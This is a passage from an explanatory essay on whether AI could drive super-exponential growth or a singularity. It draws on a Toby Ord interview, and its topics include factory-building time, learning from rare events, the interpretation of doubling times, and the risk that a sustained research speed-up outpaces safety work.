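Machines that build machines could complete each round much faster, but they would still need factories. If building plants and using them to double the economy's productive capacity takes three years, output grows by 26 percent a year. Growth is 7 percent if doubling takes ten years and 100 percent if it takes one. Output could become infinite within six years, as it does in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, only if the rounds shrank towards zero. Construction time is therefore a strong argument against infinite output, but even ten-year rounds give growth more than three times the American average, so it is a weak argument against a large rise in growth.

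Gaining experience may take longer than building factories. In the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord compared a superintelligent AI to a brilliant graduate applying for a first job. Running a large company requires knowledge of its culture and of rare events such as financial crises. He estimated that such an AI would need six months to 20 years before it could do senior work, depending on the job. Many copies could pool what they learn, but they would still have to wait for rare events to happen before learning from them.

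### Reading the signs of acceleration

A doubling time can shrink because rounds speed up or because each round achieves more, so shrinking doubling times alone don't show that a singularity is approaching. Suppose every round takes a year, and A rises by a factor of 2 in the first, 4 in the second, 16 in the third and 256 in the fourth. The average doubling time falls from twelve months to six, three and then one and a half, although the rounds never get shorter and A never becomes infinite. Ord gives a milder example. If AI ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after, and so on, growth would be super-exponential without a singularity.

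For this reason he suggests requiring leading AI companies to report how long their rounds take, especially for the main training of a model and the reinforcement learning that follows. Returns measured over a limited period aren't enough to determine whether a singularity lies ahead, because the integral depends on f at every level of A, including levels no AI has reached. An r above 1 today is some evidence for a singularity, but the trend in r and the scope for shorter rounds also matter.

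Whether growth is super-exponential can also depend on whether we measure a quantity or its logarithm. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithms of playing strength, so a program whose rating rises at a constant rate is improving exponentially in playing strength. The choice of scale can't create or remove a singularity, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite at the same time.

Some measures can even become infinite when the underlying improvement is limited. If a machine makes fewer and fewer errors until it makes none, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, but its reliability only reaches 100 percent. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. An AI with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of computer task METR tests, but it could still be worse than people at learning from few examples or having original ideas.

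### Very fast progress without infinity

Growth models of AI research may also underestimate acceleration. They usually use A for efficiency, so progress means more copies of a researcher of fixed ability. Ord calls this a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself smarter and would presumably do so whenever that helped more. Nobody has yet modelled that properly, partly because it is hard to choose a scale for intelligence.

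Progress can be dangerous without accelerating continuously. If AI made research ten times as fast and it stayed at that speed, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. In the interview, Ord said that an intelligence explosion probably won't happen but remains credible, and that even a temporary speed-up could let AI's abilities advance faster than the work on making it safe. Society might also miss the smaller accidents from which it has usually learned to regulate a technology. A company that was one year behind its rival when the speed-up began could soon be many years behind in what its systems can do.
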